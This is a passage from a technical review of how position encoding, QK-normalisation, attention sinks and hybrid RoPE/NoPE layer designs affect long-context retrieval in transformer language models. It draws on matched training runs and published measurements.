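Yang and colleagues consider 9.03 a decent score for a model with lower general abilities. A head can pass the right information to later layers that then use it poorly, and the short tasks suggest that the NoPE model's later processing was worse. The score also comes from inputs of 65,536 tokens with evidence at many depths, whereas the attention masses come from three other lengths with the evidence in the middle. The NoPE model could have attended well to the middle and badly elsewhere.

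The comparison is even harder to interpret at 128,000 tokens, because Yang and colleagues give no needle score for NoPE at that length. Lévy and colleagues found that their NoPE models failed beyond the training length, so Cohere's NoPE model may also have done poorly at that length, even though its attention on the evidence was relatively high.

Fine-tuning also changed the RoPE and NoPE models differently. Raising the base frequency altered almost every angle that the RoPE model had learned to use, whereas the NoPE model had no such angles to readjust to. Some of RoPE's disadvantage in attention may therefore come from this change. Each model was also trained only once, so differences between runs could account for some of the gap.

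### What QK-norm removes

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$q\cdot k=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta$$

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, point out that query length and key length affect attention differently. A longer query multiplies all its logits by the same factor, which sharpens its attention. Doubling the query in the four-token example from the background section would change the logits from 3, 0, 1 and 1 to 6, 0, 2 and 2, and raise the first token's weight from 0.76 to 0.96. A longer key scales up one token's logit, positive or negative, for every query. QK-norm gives all queries a similar length and does the same for keys, so a head has to rely almost entirely on the angles between queries and keys.

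Normalisation also limits the logits. Normalised queries and keys have a length of $\sqrt{d_k}$, so after the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 11.3 for the 128 coordinates in Cohere's heads. If every filler token has a logit of 0, a token whose key points in the same direction as the query gets a weight of 0.91 at 8,000 tokens and 0.39 at 128,000. If the cosine between the key and the query is 0.7, the weights are 0.26 and 0.02.

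However, QK-norm usually includes learned gains, which multiply the normalised coordinates. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) stresses that training can raise these gains, so the architecture doesn't fix the limit. Doubling the gains on both queries and keys makes every logit four times as large. But the gains are the same for every token, as Tao and colleagues note, so they can't make one query sharper than another or give an important token a longer key.

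Tao and colleagues tested whether models use these lengths. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped the lengths of keys between different texts while keeping each key's direction. This raised the loss by 0.188 in the standard model but by only 0.00012 in the QK-norm model. However, their QK-norm normalises the keys of all heads in a layer together, so a token can still have a long key in one head and a short one in another. When they swapped lengths separately within each head, the loss rose by 0.77 in the standard model and 0.63 in the QK-norm model. This layerwise QK-norm therefore removes less information than the explanation suggests. A headwise version, which normalises each head separately, would remove the rest.

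A test on models with 7 billion parameters compared attention on inserted evidence with attention on distracting text, in inputs of 32 to 600 tokens. With one piece of evidence, the contrast was 0.272 in the standard model and 0.238 in the model with QK-norm. The contrast was also lower with QK-norm for two pieces of evidence, but only slightly lower for three (0.415, compared with 0.418 in the standard model).

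### Does QK-norm weaken the sink?

In the Cohere models, QK-norm greatly reduced the attention on the first ten tokens and moved much of it to irrelevant text. Other researchers have found almost no such effect on short inputs. Sun and colleagues' model with QK-norm had a sink in 42% of its heads, compared with 46% in their standard model. Tao and colleagues measured average attention on the first token in inputs of 512 tokens and found 3.9% without QK-norm and 4.2% with it. Both figures are only about three times what the token would receive if attention were spread evenly, so neither model had much of a sink. These models had trained on just 20 billion tokens, which may be too few for a strong sink to form.

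Input length could explain the disagreement. Suppose the sink's logit is 7 above each filler token's in a model with QK-norm and 11 above in a model without it. In a 64-token input, the sink gets a weight of 0.95 in the first model and more than 0.99 in the second, so both would count as having strong sinks. At 32,000 tokens, the weights are 0.03 and 0.65. QK-norm may therefore weaken the sink at every length, but noticeably only when the input contains enough filler. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring the same pair of models at lengths from 64 to 32,000 tokens.

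### A much flatter distribution

Yang and colleagues also report attention entropy for the two models with RoPE. They argue that QK-norm brings the logits closer together, which spreads attention over more tokens. They don't give the unit for entropy, but we can work it out from the maximum entropy at each length.

| Length in tokens | Maximum in nats | Maximum in bits | RoPE | RoPE with QK-norm |
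|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 6.02 | 10.71 |
| 32,000 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 6.95 | 12.46 |
| 128,000 | 11.8 | 17.0 | 7.62 | 14.14 |

If the weights in each distribution sum to one, the entropies must be in bits, because all three QK-norm values are above the maximum possible in nats. The effective number of tokens therefore rises from 65 to 124 and then 197 for RoPE, and from about 1,700 to 5,600 and then 18,000 for QK-norm. The last figure is 14% of the longest input.

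Some of this gap could simply reflect RoPE's stronger sink, because a head with a third of its attention on one token has less to spread over the others. If $p$ is the weight on the sink, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H=h(p)+(1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of a two-way split between the sink and everything else, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the remaining attention, rescaled to sum to one. At 128,000 tokens, the first ten tokens receive 0.346 of the RoPE model's attention. If all of that falls on one token, $h(p)$ is 0.93 bits and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is 10.2 bits, or about 1,200 effective tokens. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages, but the sink seems to account for only part of the difference. Even without its sink, the RoPE model would spread its attention over a fifteenth as many tokens as the QK-norm model.

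Yang and colleagues removed the first ten tokens and the last 3% of the input before plotting these distributions. If they did the same before computing entropy, the table excludes the sink, so the sink can't explain the gap. The order of averaging matters more, because combining the heads before computing entropy can raise the result. They may have done this, since they describe the distributions as aggregated.

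### Small design choices that add up

QK-norm's effect on long inputs also appears in OlmPool, a much larger set of matched runs. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each. They then raised the RoPE base frequency and trained each model on another 10 billion tokens, in inputs of 64,000 tokens. All the models use RoPE, so OlmPool provides no evidence about NoPE. According to Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026), Llama 3 is unusually easy to extend to long inputs, but its training data are secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the data or the design was responsible.

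The models differ in four ways. Some use QK-norm, and some of those also normalise each block's output instead of its input. Some use sliding-window attention in three of every four layers. Some use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. Some trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens before their context was extended, and the rest trained on 8,192.

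Bertsch and colleagues mainly compare scores on HELMET, a benchmark that combines retrieval with tasks such as question answering and ranking passages. At 32,000 tokens, the scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Replacing Olmo 3's combination of QK-norm and output normalisation with plain input normalisation raised its score by 6 points, while making the opposite change to Llama 3's design lowered its score by 3.8 points.

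Those changes alter two things at once, but two pairs of models in the full results isolate the effect of QK-norm. Both models in each pair normalise the input of each block and have the same initialisation wherever their parameters match.

| Design | Without QK-norm, 32,000 tokens | With QK-norm, 32,000 tokens | Without QK-norm, 64,000 tokens | With QK-norm, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
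| Llama 3 style | 52.4 | 51.4 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| Olmo 3 style | 53.7 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 39.1 |

Bertsch and colleagues also trained four pairs of models that differ only in their random initialisation. Scores within those pairs differ by up to 4.5 points at 32,000 tokens and 4.8 at 64,000. The one-point drop with QK-norm in the Llama design at 32,000 tokens could be chance, but the other three drops are larger than any difference within the pairs. In both designs, QK-norm lowered scores more at 64,000 tokens, as we would expect if it limits how strongly a head can favour relevant text over a growing amount of filler.

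The other choices did little harm alone but much more in combination. Sliding windows lowered scores by about one point in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of nine points in models with it. The worst model combined sliding windows, grouped-query attention and the headwise form of QK-norm. The number of the four choices a model had explained 67% of the variance in scores, or 61% when the team predicted each model's score from the other 25 models. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that each choice restricts what attention can express, and that a model can compensate for one restriction but not for several.

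Developers could easily overlook this drawback because the models had similar training losses and short-task scores, and these predicted long-context scores poorly. More training did not remove it. After extension on 50 billion tokens, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama design had after one billion. In a longer comparison of two designs, the gap persisted to 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

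QK-norm can still help keep training stable. All the runs that normalised block outputs but did not use QK-norm diverged before 140 billion tokens, and Khan and colleagues needed it, or a little RoPE, to stabilise some of their NoPE models. A developer who drops it to improve performance on long inputs may need another way to stabilise training.

### Stronger sinks and better scores

Bertsch and colleagues also measured attention in all 26 models on 100 long documents, counting the first hundred visible tokens as the sink. Models with stronger sinks tended to have better long-context scores, with an $R^2$ of 0.38. This contradicts the view that sinks waste attention and fits the Cohere result, in which the model with the weakest sink was also the worst at retrieval.

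The correlation doesn't establish that a strong sink helps, because design choices affect both the sink and the scores. QK-norm weakened the sink and lowered scores. Sliding-window models without QK-norm also had weaker sinks in their full-attention layers, and sliding windows lowered scores too. By our calculation from the published HELMET results at 32,000 tokens, QK-norm alone accounts for 30% of the variance in scores. Dividing the models into four groups, by whether they have QK-norm and sliding windows, accounts for 53%. The sink could therefore predict scores about as well as it does only because it correlates with these design choices. A correlation among models with the same normalisation and attention layers would be much better evidence that the sink itself helps, but Bertsch and colleagues don't report that comparison.

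The matched pairs provide firmer evidence about QK-norm because the researchers chose which models had it. They show that it lowers scores on long inputs in these designs. But QK-norm changes the attention sink, the sharpness of attention and the course of training together, so the pairs don't show which of these changes lowers the scores.

The two studies conflict on entropy. Yang and colleagues found much higher entropy with QK-norm and attributed the poor retrieval to it. In OlmPool, QK-norm lowered entropy, and higher entropy was associated with better scores. A strong sink and high entropy can occur together. A head that puts half its attention on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over 10,000 tokens has an entropy of 7.6 bits, while a head that has no sink and attends evenly to 100 recent tokens has an entropy of 6.6 bits.

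Differences in method may explain why the two studies found that QK-norm moved attention entropy in opposite directions. Bertsch and colleagues computed entropy for each head on natural documents, whereas Yang and colleagues used needle tests and aggregated distributions. If QK-norm heads attend narrowly but to different places, entropy would be low for each head but could be high for the aggregated distribution. Most of the OlmPool models with QK-norm also use the layerwise form, and all of them were trained on far fewer tokens than Cohere's. Computing entropy both ways on the same models would show whether aggregation explains the discrepancy.

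The studies agree that models with QK-norm put less attention on the evidence. Every OlmPool model with QK-norm put less attention on the needle at the end of the prompt than the models without it. Across the whole set, however, attention on the needle correlated at most slightly with long-context scores.

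## Matched training runs: models that combine RoPE and NoPE

In the Cohere runs, the NoPE model put more attention on the evidence than the RoPE model but was worse at predicting ordinary text. Yang and colleagues tried to get both advantages by training a hybrid model that alternates NoPE and RoPE layers. Its size, data and training schedule matched those of the RoPE and NoPE models. They pretrained the hybrid once, with a RoPE base of 10,000, and then fine-tuned separate copies with different settings.

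### Where each kind of layer attends

Yang and colleagues measured attention in the hybrid models the same way as in the pure models, with the evidence about halfway through the input, but averaged it separately for the NoPE and RoPE layers. The table shows results for the hybrid that kept its original RoPE base of 10,000.

| Length in tokens | Layers | First ten tokens | Evidence | Question and completion | Everything else |
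|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | NoPE | 0.390 | 0.0952 | 0.041 | 0.474 |
| 8,000 | RoPE | 0.126 | 0.0102 | 0.330 | 0.534 |
| 32,000 | NoPE | 0.328 | 0.0765 | 0.029 | 0.567 |
| 32,000 | RoPE | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 0.314 | 0.681 |
| 128,000 | NoPE | 0.299 | 0.0444 | 0.014 | 0.643 |
| 128,000 | RoPE | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.277 | 0.723 |

The NoPE layers have a strong sink and put 4% to 10% of their attention on the evidence. That share falls by about half as the input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, compared with 97% in the pure RoPE model. The RoPE layers have lost their sink by 32,000 tokens and put almost no attention on the evidence, but they attend to the question 8 to 20 times as much as the NoPE layers do. Yang and colleagues call this a division of labour, in which RoPE layers gather local information and NoPE layers retrieve distant information. It developed in ordinary training, without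 a special loss or data.

It's less clear that the RoPE layers attend only to nearby text. At 32,000 tokens, 0.68 of their attention goes to filler, and the published figures don't separate nearby filler from distant filler. If the RoPE layers spread that attention evenly over all the filler, a 20-token sentence in the middle would get about 0.0004, the same share as the evidence gets. So these layers don't pick out the evidence, but they may still attend to a good deal of distant filler.

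### Why a larger RoPE base hurts

Raising the base usually helps a pure RoPE model with long inputs, because slower rotation lets its heads attend further back. It made the hybrid worse on long inputs. The table gives needle scores out of 10 at 128,000 tokens and the evidence mass in the NoPE layers (all layers for the pure RoPE model).

| Model | Evidence mass at 32,000 tokens | Evidence mass at 128,000 tokens | Needle score at 128,000 tokens |
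|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, base 10,000 | 0.0765 | 0.0444 | 8.04 |
| Hybrid, base 100,000 | 0.0778 | 0.0419 | 7.46 |
| Hybrid, base 2 million | 0.0712 | 0.0401 | 7.02 |
| Hybrid, base 4 million | 0.0369 | 0.0307 | 6.20 |
| Hybrid, base 10,000, window on RoPE layers | 0.0742 | 0.0467 | 9.56 |
| Pure RoPE, base 2 million | 0.0201 | 0.0010 | 7.40 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to noise. With a larger base, the RoPE layers concentrate less on recent text, and at 32,000 tokens their attention on the question drops from 0.314 to 0.223. These layers then mix more filler from distant text into each token's representation. The next NoPE layer computes its queries and keys from those representations, so the evidence becomes harder to match. A hybrid gains little from extending the reach of its RoPE layers, because its NoPE layers can already attend to the whole input.

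But the hybrids with larger bases also had more to relearn, like the pure RoPE model after its change of base. The hybrid with the largest base was already worse at 8,000 tokens, where its NoPE layers put an attention weight of 0.055 on the evidence instead of 0.095. Either the larger base or the relearning could explain this. Pretraining a hybrid with a large base from the start would show whether the harm comes from the base itself or only from changing it.

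### Limiting the RoPE layers to a window

If the problem is that the RoPE layers attend to distant filler, preventing them from doing so should help. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy with the base still at 10,000 and the RoPE layers' attention restricted to the most recent 8,192 tokens. Its needle score at 128,000 tokens was 9.56, compared with 8.04 without the window.

The attention figures support only part of the explanation. If noise had kept the NoPE layers from finding the evidence, removing the noise should have raised their attention to the evidence by more than the observed change, from 0.0444 to 0.0467. The five hybrids rank in the same order by attention mass on the evidence at 128,000 tokens as by needle score, but the changes in the two measures aren't proportional. Raising the RoPE base to 4 million cut the mass by 0.0137 and the score by 1.84 points. At that rate,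 the 0.0023 increase in mass from the window would have raised the score by about 0.3 points, but the score rose by 1.5.

The pure RoPE model fits even worse. Its evidence mass is only 0.001, yet its score of 7.40 beats those of the hybrids with bases of 2 and 4 million, which put 16 to 20 times as much attention on the evidence when averaged over all their layers. The window therefore mostly improves something other than the amount of attention on the evidence. Perhaps the NoPE layers retrieve about as much as before, and later layers can use what they retrieve more easily once the RoPE layers stop adding distant filler.

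The window also prevents the RoPE layers from attending over distances longer than any in fine-tuning, which used sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. Comparing the two hybrids at 64,000 tokens would separate this benefit from that of removing filler, but their published scores are all at 128,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues, of the OpenMOSS research team, found that windows also help layers without RoPE. They trained a 776-million-parameter model on inputs of about 4,000 tokens. Three of every four layers used linear attention, whose running state gradually forgets older tokens, and the fourth used softmax attention without position encoding. They then changed how the trained model ran on longer inputs. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on one of RULER's single-needle tasks.

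| Change after training | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Logits in NoPE layers scaled with the logarithm of length | 99 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear layers limited to a 4,096-token window | 99 | 96 | 92 | 53 |
| Both | 99 | 99 | 99 | 90 |

The window made by far the larger difference. Unfamiliar rotation angles can't be the reason, because the linear layers don't use rotation. Like RoPE layers, however, they have a built-in dependence on distance, and the window kept that distance within the range covered in training. Scaling the logits, which counters dilution in the NoPE layers, helped much more once the window was in place. Dilution was therefore a secondary problem in this model, and it became visible only after the linear layers had stopped failing.

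The best window size depends on the stage of training. In hybrids that combine NoPE layers with sliding-window layers, Liu and colleagues found that after a first stage of training on short inputs, shorter windows gave better results beyond the training length. When they trained the models further on 32,000-token inputs, 128-token windows became a disadvantage. The query and key matrices changed far more in the windowed layers than in the NoPE layers, which meant that much of the learning went into layers that could attend to only 128 tokens. Widening the window to 2,048 tokens for this stage gave the best results at both sizes they tested.

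### A longer run, and which change mattered

Yang and colleagues also trained two models on 5 trillion tokens. One used RoPE in every layer, and the other had three RoPE layers with a 4,096-token attention window for every NoPE layer. They trained both on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, raising the RoPE base in steps to 8 million for the pure RoPE model and keeping it constant for the hybrid.

| Test | Model | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
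|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER retrieval | Pure RoPE | 96.6 | 89.1 | 83.0 | 57.1 |
| RULER retrieval | Hybrid | 96.1 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 74.8 |
| RULER question answering | Pure RoPE | 53.5 | 45.5 | 36.0 | 30.0 |
| RULER question answering | Hybrid | 55.5 | 49.0 | 46.0 | 42.5 |

The hybrid's advantage was largest in retrieval at twice the training length, but it already led by 7 points at 128,000 tokens. The plain needle test did not show this difference, since both models scored 9.99 at that length. The two performed about equally on short tasks, so the hybrid avoided the pure NoPE model's drop in performance. It also trained nearly twice as fast on 128,000-token inputs, because three quarters of its layers attend only within the window.

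These two models differ in both windows and position encoding, so the comparison doesn't show which difference produced the gain. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) tested three models from another team that separate the two changes. Each has 665 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The first uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second replaces every other layer with a sliding-window layer of 128 tokens. The third has the same windows and also drops RoPE from its global layers, the ones that attend to the whole input.

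At 16,000 tokens, their overall RULER scores were 47.1, 47.2 and 58.3. After further training at 32,000 tokens, the scores at that length were 43.3, 45.7 and 53.9. Windows alone added little, and most of the improvement came from removing RoPE from the global layers. This fits the Cohere results if windows help mainly when other layers can retrieve distant text well without RoPE.

### Hit rate and entropy in each head

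Averages over layers can't show whether the NoPE layers contain many useful heads or a few very good ones. Liu and colleagues looked at individual heads in models that mix RoPE and NoPE heads within each layer. Mixing them this way avoids a complication of the Cohere design, where the two kinds of attention are always at different depths. They compared each head's normalised attention entropy with its hit rate (how often the target ranked among the head's top 64 tokens) on a needle task of about 4,000 tokens.

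In models with equal numbers of RoPE and NoPE heads, the NoPE heads had higher hit rates and higher entropy, and more of them qualified as retrieval heads. Among NoPE heads, those with higher entropy spread their attention more widely and tended to find the evidence less often. RoPE heads mostly had low hit rates and low entropy, as we would expect from heads that attend to a few recent tokens. The same pattern appeared in models that alternated RoPE and NoPE layers, whichever kind came first.

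Liu and colleagues trained models with 376 and 776 million parameters at three ratios of RoPE to NoPE heads. Three to one was best in most cases, both within the training length and beyond it. This suggests that NoPE heads aren't solely responsible for long-range retrieval, since adding more of them would then be expected to improve it. In models with more NoPE heads, some of these heads reached high hit rates, but others had high entropy and few hits. Cohere tested three ratios of RoPE to NoPE layers and also chose three to one, though partly for speed.

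A test with noise seems to contradict the division of labour more directly. In the models with equal numbers of heads, Liu and colleagues added random noise to either the NoPE heads or the others, then measured scores on RULER and on BABILong, which tests reasoning about facts scattered through a long text. Noise in the RoPE heads lowered scores more than noise in the NoPE heads. The same was true when sliding-window or linear attention replaced RoPE.

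In the sliding-window version, noise did more harm in the RoPE heads than in the NoPE heads, but this doesn't mean that the RoPE heads do the retrieving. Each RoPE head sees only 128 tokens. Even if every one of the larger model's twelve layers extended that reach by a full window, it would cover only about 1,500 tokens of a 4,000-token input, so evidence further away must pass through a NoPE head at some point. The RoPE heads are probably needed for almost everything else, such as interpreting the question and wording the answer. Repeating the comparison on questions with no distant evidence would show how much of the damage has nothing to do with retrieval.

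So the evidence does enter through the NoPE layers, but retrieval requires more than those layers. The noise test also used inputs within the training length, where the position-biased heads should be most reliable, so their contribution could be different at 64,000 tokens.

RoPE heads can also take on the retrieving role. When Liu and colleagues combined global RoPE heads with sliding-window or linear attention, the local heads took over the low-entropy region and the RoPE heads came to resemble the NoPE heads of the other hybrids. They couldn't check whether NoPE heads show their usual pattern when the model has no other kind of head, because the loss of their pure NoPE model fluctuated so much that the pattern collapsed during training. Whether a head takes on the retrieving role may depend partly on whether it can attend to the whole input and whether other heads already cover the nearby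 text.

### Matching by content and by position

Even if global RoPE heads can take on the role, removing RoPE changes how the model finds information. Enouen and Galhotra gave models a list of objects in boxes and asked which box held a particular object. A model can answer by remembering where the object came in the list or by matching the object's name. To tell these methods apart, they ran the model on a second prompt with a different arrangement and copied its internal representation from that run into the first. They chose the prompts so that, after this change, each method would lead to a different box.

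All three models trained to separate the effects of windows and RoPE matched by content more often than by position. At a training length of 16,000 tokens, the ratio of positional to content-based answers was 0.30 with RoPE throughout, 0.40 with windows added, and 0.14 with windows and RoPE removed from the global layers. A simple classifier could read an item's place in the list from the model's representations with 94.8% accuracy when RoPE was used throughout, but only 82.7% when the global layers had none. It identified the object with about 99% accuracy in both models.

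Enouen and Galhotra found the same tendency in 22 released models. All 13 that apply RoPE uniformly had higher ratios than the 9 that vary it between layers. However, the gap between the two groups is narrow (0.59 and 0.53), and the second group includes Gemma 3, which applies RoPE in every layer and varies only the base.

Content matching is less reliable when several items look alike. On a task that required retrieving several needles at once, the model with NoPE global layers scored 85.7 and the pure RoPE model scored 35.0. Enouen and Galhotra then wrote a harder test with four needles, each labelled by a key of four hyphenated words, and asked for only one of them.

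| Words that the keys share | Pure RoPE | Windows, RoPE in all layers | Windows, NoPE in global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| 1 of 4 | 90.8 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| 2 of 4 | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| 3 of 4 | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

These are scores at 16,000 tokens, and the order was the same at 32,000. Pure RoPE scored best at every level of similarity. The NoPE design's higher average on RULER therefore depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. A user who searches a contract for one of many near-identical clauses might be better off with pure RoPE.

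RoPE models can also match by content, and they seem to use different pairs of coordinates for this than for tracking position. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) traces retrieval and position modelling in RoPE transformers to different rotation frequencies. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues discuss found that pairs that rotate slowly carry meaning and pairs that rotate fast carry position. A slow pair barely turns over short distances, so it acts almost like NoPE until the input gets long.

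Conversely, the NoPE layers of a hybrid still respond to position. Dawes and colleagues show how this information reaches them from the local layers. In an untrained sliding-window layer, each output is roughly an average over the last $w$ tokens. Two outputs that are $d$ tokens apart average many of the same tokens, so their cosine similarity is about

$$c(d)\approx\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{w}\right)$$

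With a window of 128 tokens, outputs 32 tokens apart have a similarity of 0.75, and outputs more than 128 tokens apart have a similarity of zero, regardless of input length.

A NoPE layer can use this signal if its query and key matrices give similar vectors a high score. In trained models with 350 million parameters, Dawes and colleagues found that NoPE layers gave higher logits to nearby tokens, and that this preference appeared very early in training. When the sliding-window layers had no RoPE either, models with large windows did not develop a stable preference and their loss became much worse. The NoPE layers depend on the local layers for information about token order, which is another reason why noise in the local heads could do so much damage.

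### Mixtures in released models

Several developers combine RoPE and NoPE layers in their models. Cohere's Command R7B has three RoPE layers with a 4,096-token window for every NoPE layer, according to Enouen and Galhotra, and SmolLM3 has the same ratio without windows. Meta calls Llama 4's design iRoPE. Liu and colleagues say it uses RoPE in only some layers and restricts those layers to a window on inputs beyond the training length. Sebastian Raschka describes Tiny Aya and Arcee Trinity as using RoPE in their sliding-window layers but not in their global ones. Google's Gemma 4 applies RoPE to only some of the coordinates in its global layers.

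Kimi K3, the linear hybrid without any RoPE, inherited that design from an earlier model, Kimi Linear. The Kimi Linear report, as Sebastian Raschka summarises it, gives two practical reasons for the design: without RoPE, the global layers run more efficiently, and developers don't have to retune RoPE when they extend the context. The small matched runs also suggest a gain in quality, since Liu and colleagues found that linear hybrids handled long inputs better when their global layers had no RoPE.

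Moonshot advertises a context of one million tokens for Kimi K3, but nobody has shown how its attention behaves at that length. Rizwan and colleagues note that the model's report gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but no attention measurements, while published measurements of the sink stop at 128,000. They specified a procedure for measuring Kimi K3's sink mass at seven lengths, from 4,000 tokens to one million, but hadn't run it when they published. Their own experiments stop at 768 tokens, and their small imitation of Kimi K3 never learned the retrieval task, answering 6% of questions correctly when guessing would give 8%.

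Researchers would also learn little about NoPE in Kimi K3 from sink mass alone, because the model's global layers have a gate that can shrink a head's output to almost nothing, so a sink is less necessary. To test the division of labour at a million tokens, they would have to measure how much attention the global layers put on the evidence, as Cohere did at 128,000.

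## Observation: attention in RoPE models within and beyond the training length

The matched runs show that position encoding affects where attention goes, but their averages don't show which part of the rotation is responsible. Other researchers have split the attention in trained RoPE models by distance and by pair of coordinates. They find that, within the training length, models rely heavily on pairs that rotate slowly. On longer inputs, these pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the attention sink can disappear.

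### The U-shaped pattern

Relative position encodings such as RoPE are often meant to make attention fade with distance. *HoPE* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in models with 125 million parameters trained on 512-token inputs. To remove the effect of content, the researchers made each test input a start marker followed by one random token, repeated. They averaged the attention logits over all heads and layers for 5,000 inputs. The logits fell over the nearest tokens and rose again towards the start of the input, forming a U. Models with learned position vectors or a learned bias for distance had the same pattern, so it isn't peculiar to RoPE.

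In the RoPE model, most of the U shape came from pairs that make between half a turn and one full turn over the training length. If a pair's query and key coordinates point the same way, its contribution to the logit follows a cosine that starts high, reaches its lowest point after half a turn and then climbs. A pair with a wavelength of 700 tokens is lowest at a distance of 350 and is still climbing at 512, the training length. On a longer input it continues to a peak at 700, so tokens at that distance get a boost that did not occur in training. At 1,024 tokens, Yuhan Chen and colleagues saw abnormal logits of this kind in the first layer and disrupted attention patterns in the layers above.

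### Frequency bands

Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found a similar part of the spectrum by measuring the lengths of query and key coordinates instead of logits. In every model they examined, one pair or a narrow band of pairs was much longer than the rest, which allows it to dominate the logit. They predict its place by asking which pair's cosine varies most over the training length $L$. The answer is a pair that makes 0.58 of a turn. With $D$ coordinates and a base of $b$, its index is

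$$j^{*}=\frac{D}{2}\,\log_b\!\left(\frac{L}{3.66}\right)$$

The last column of the table is our calculation of how far the measured pair turns over the training length.

| Model | Training length | Base | Predicted pair | Measured pair | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8,192 | 10,000 | 107 of 128 | 116.7 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 10,000 | 49 of 64 | 53.5 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8,192 | 500,000 | 38 of 64 | 43.4 | 0.18 |
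| Phi-3 Small | 8,192 | 1 million | 36 of 64 | 36.7 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40,960 | 1 million | 43 of 64 | 51.0 | 0.11 |

The formula gives a rough estimate of where the band lies. Frequencies fall geometrically from pair to pair, so an error of a few places in the index is a large error in frequency. Except in Phi-3, the measured band rotates only a fifth to a half as far as predicted. The measured index is also an average over heads and layers, which may use different pairs.

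Training length probably matters because it limits the distances over which a model can learn to use information. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) separated training length from these distances by keeping every input at 4,096 tokens and changing only its structure. Each input consisted of blocks of noisy tokens that shared a hidden value, with block lengths from 32 to 2,048 tokens. As the blocks got longer, a small two-layer model shifted to lower RoPE frequencies, with an average frequency of about 3.02 divided by the block length.

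Their theory predicts almost the same number. A pair with frequency $\theta$ can order distances only up to half a turn, or $\pi/\theta$ tokens, after which its cosine repeats earlier values. Faster pairs separate nearby distances better. The best pair for information spread over $W$ tokens is therefore the fastest one that still covers all $W$, which has frequency $\pi/W$. Ordinary text has useful information at many distances, so the theory doesn't give a single best frequency for a language model.

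Pairs slower than the band barely turn within the training length. When Oka and colleagues stopped the slowest quarter of pairs in Llama 3 from rotating, perplexity on 4,096 tokens stayed at 2.29. In Llama 2, stopping the slowest tenth raised perplexity only from 2.54 to 2.58, but stopping the slowest quarter, which includes the band, raised it above 100. In Phi-3, stopping the slowest tenth raised it from 2.84 to 46. Oka and colleagues suggest that the slowest pairs may contribute little to performance, except in Phi-3. But their test removes only the rotation, so it doesn't show that the model can do without the coordinates themselves.

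### What retrieval heads need from RoPE

Retrieval heads depend heavily on those coordinates. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, first tested whether a larger base stops such heads from forming. A head counted as a retrieval head if its most-attended token at the answer position fell in the needle in more than a tenth of trials. Llama-2-7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both with a base of 500,000, had 47 and 87, and Qwen2.5-7B, with a base of one million, had 59.

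We see no sign in these counts that a larger base prevents retrieval heads, but we can't rule it out from four models that also differ in data and design. A model's count can also change during training. In OLMo-2 checkpoints, Bayram found about 100 retrieval heads for the first two trillion tokens and 300 to 449 at most later points, far more than in the finished model.

The retrieval heads matter for the task. Disabling all 87 in OLMo-2 reduced recall from 1.00 to zero, while disabling 87 random other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same test reduced recall only to 0.58. Bayram then kept the heads active and set some coordinates to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2 at 4,096 tokens.

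| Coordinates set to zero in each head, of 128 | Recall, slowest coordinates | Recall, random coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Removing the 16 slowest coordinates from other heads in the same layers did not affect recall. Removing them from the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same change cut recall to 0.31 but also raised perplexity by 10%, so the coordinates also serve other purposes in that model.

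Retrieval heads may use these coordinates to match content, because their match hardly changes with distance. This explanation fits better than Bayram's suggestion that retrieval needs them because they encode long-range position. By our calculation, the 16 slowest coordinates in OLMo-2 turn by at most 2.4 degrees over 4,096 tokens, which carries almost no information about position. Content matching also reconciles the two experiments, because Oka and colleagues stopped the slow coordinates from rotating but kept their content, whereas Bayram deleted the content too.

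The result depends somewhat on how one identifies the heads. In Mistral-7B, deleting slow coordinates from heads classified as non-retrieval also destroyed recall in one run. When Bayram instead chose the heads by their attention while the model wrote the answer, this no longer happened and the main effect became stronger. Bayram tested only needle retrieval, and ran all but one of these deletion tests at 4,096 tokens and the other at 8,192, so the experiments don't cover what happens when the slow pairs rotate through large angles.

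### How a sink works, and how it fails

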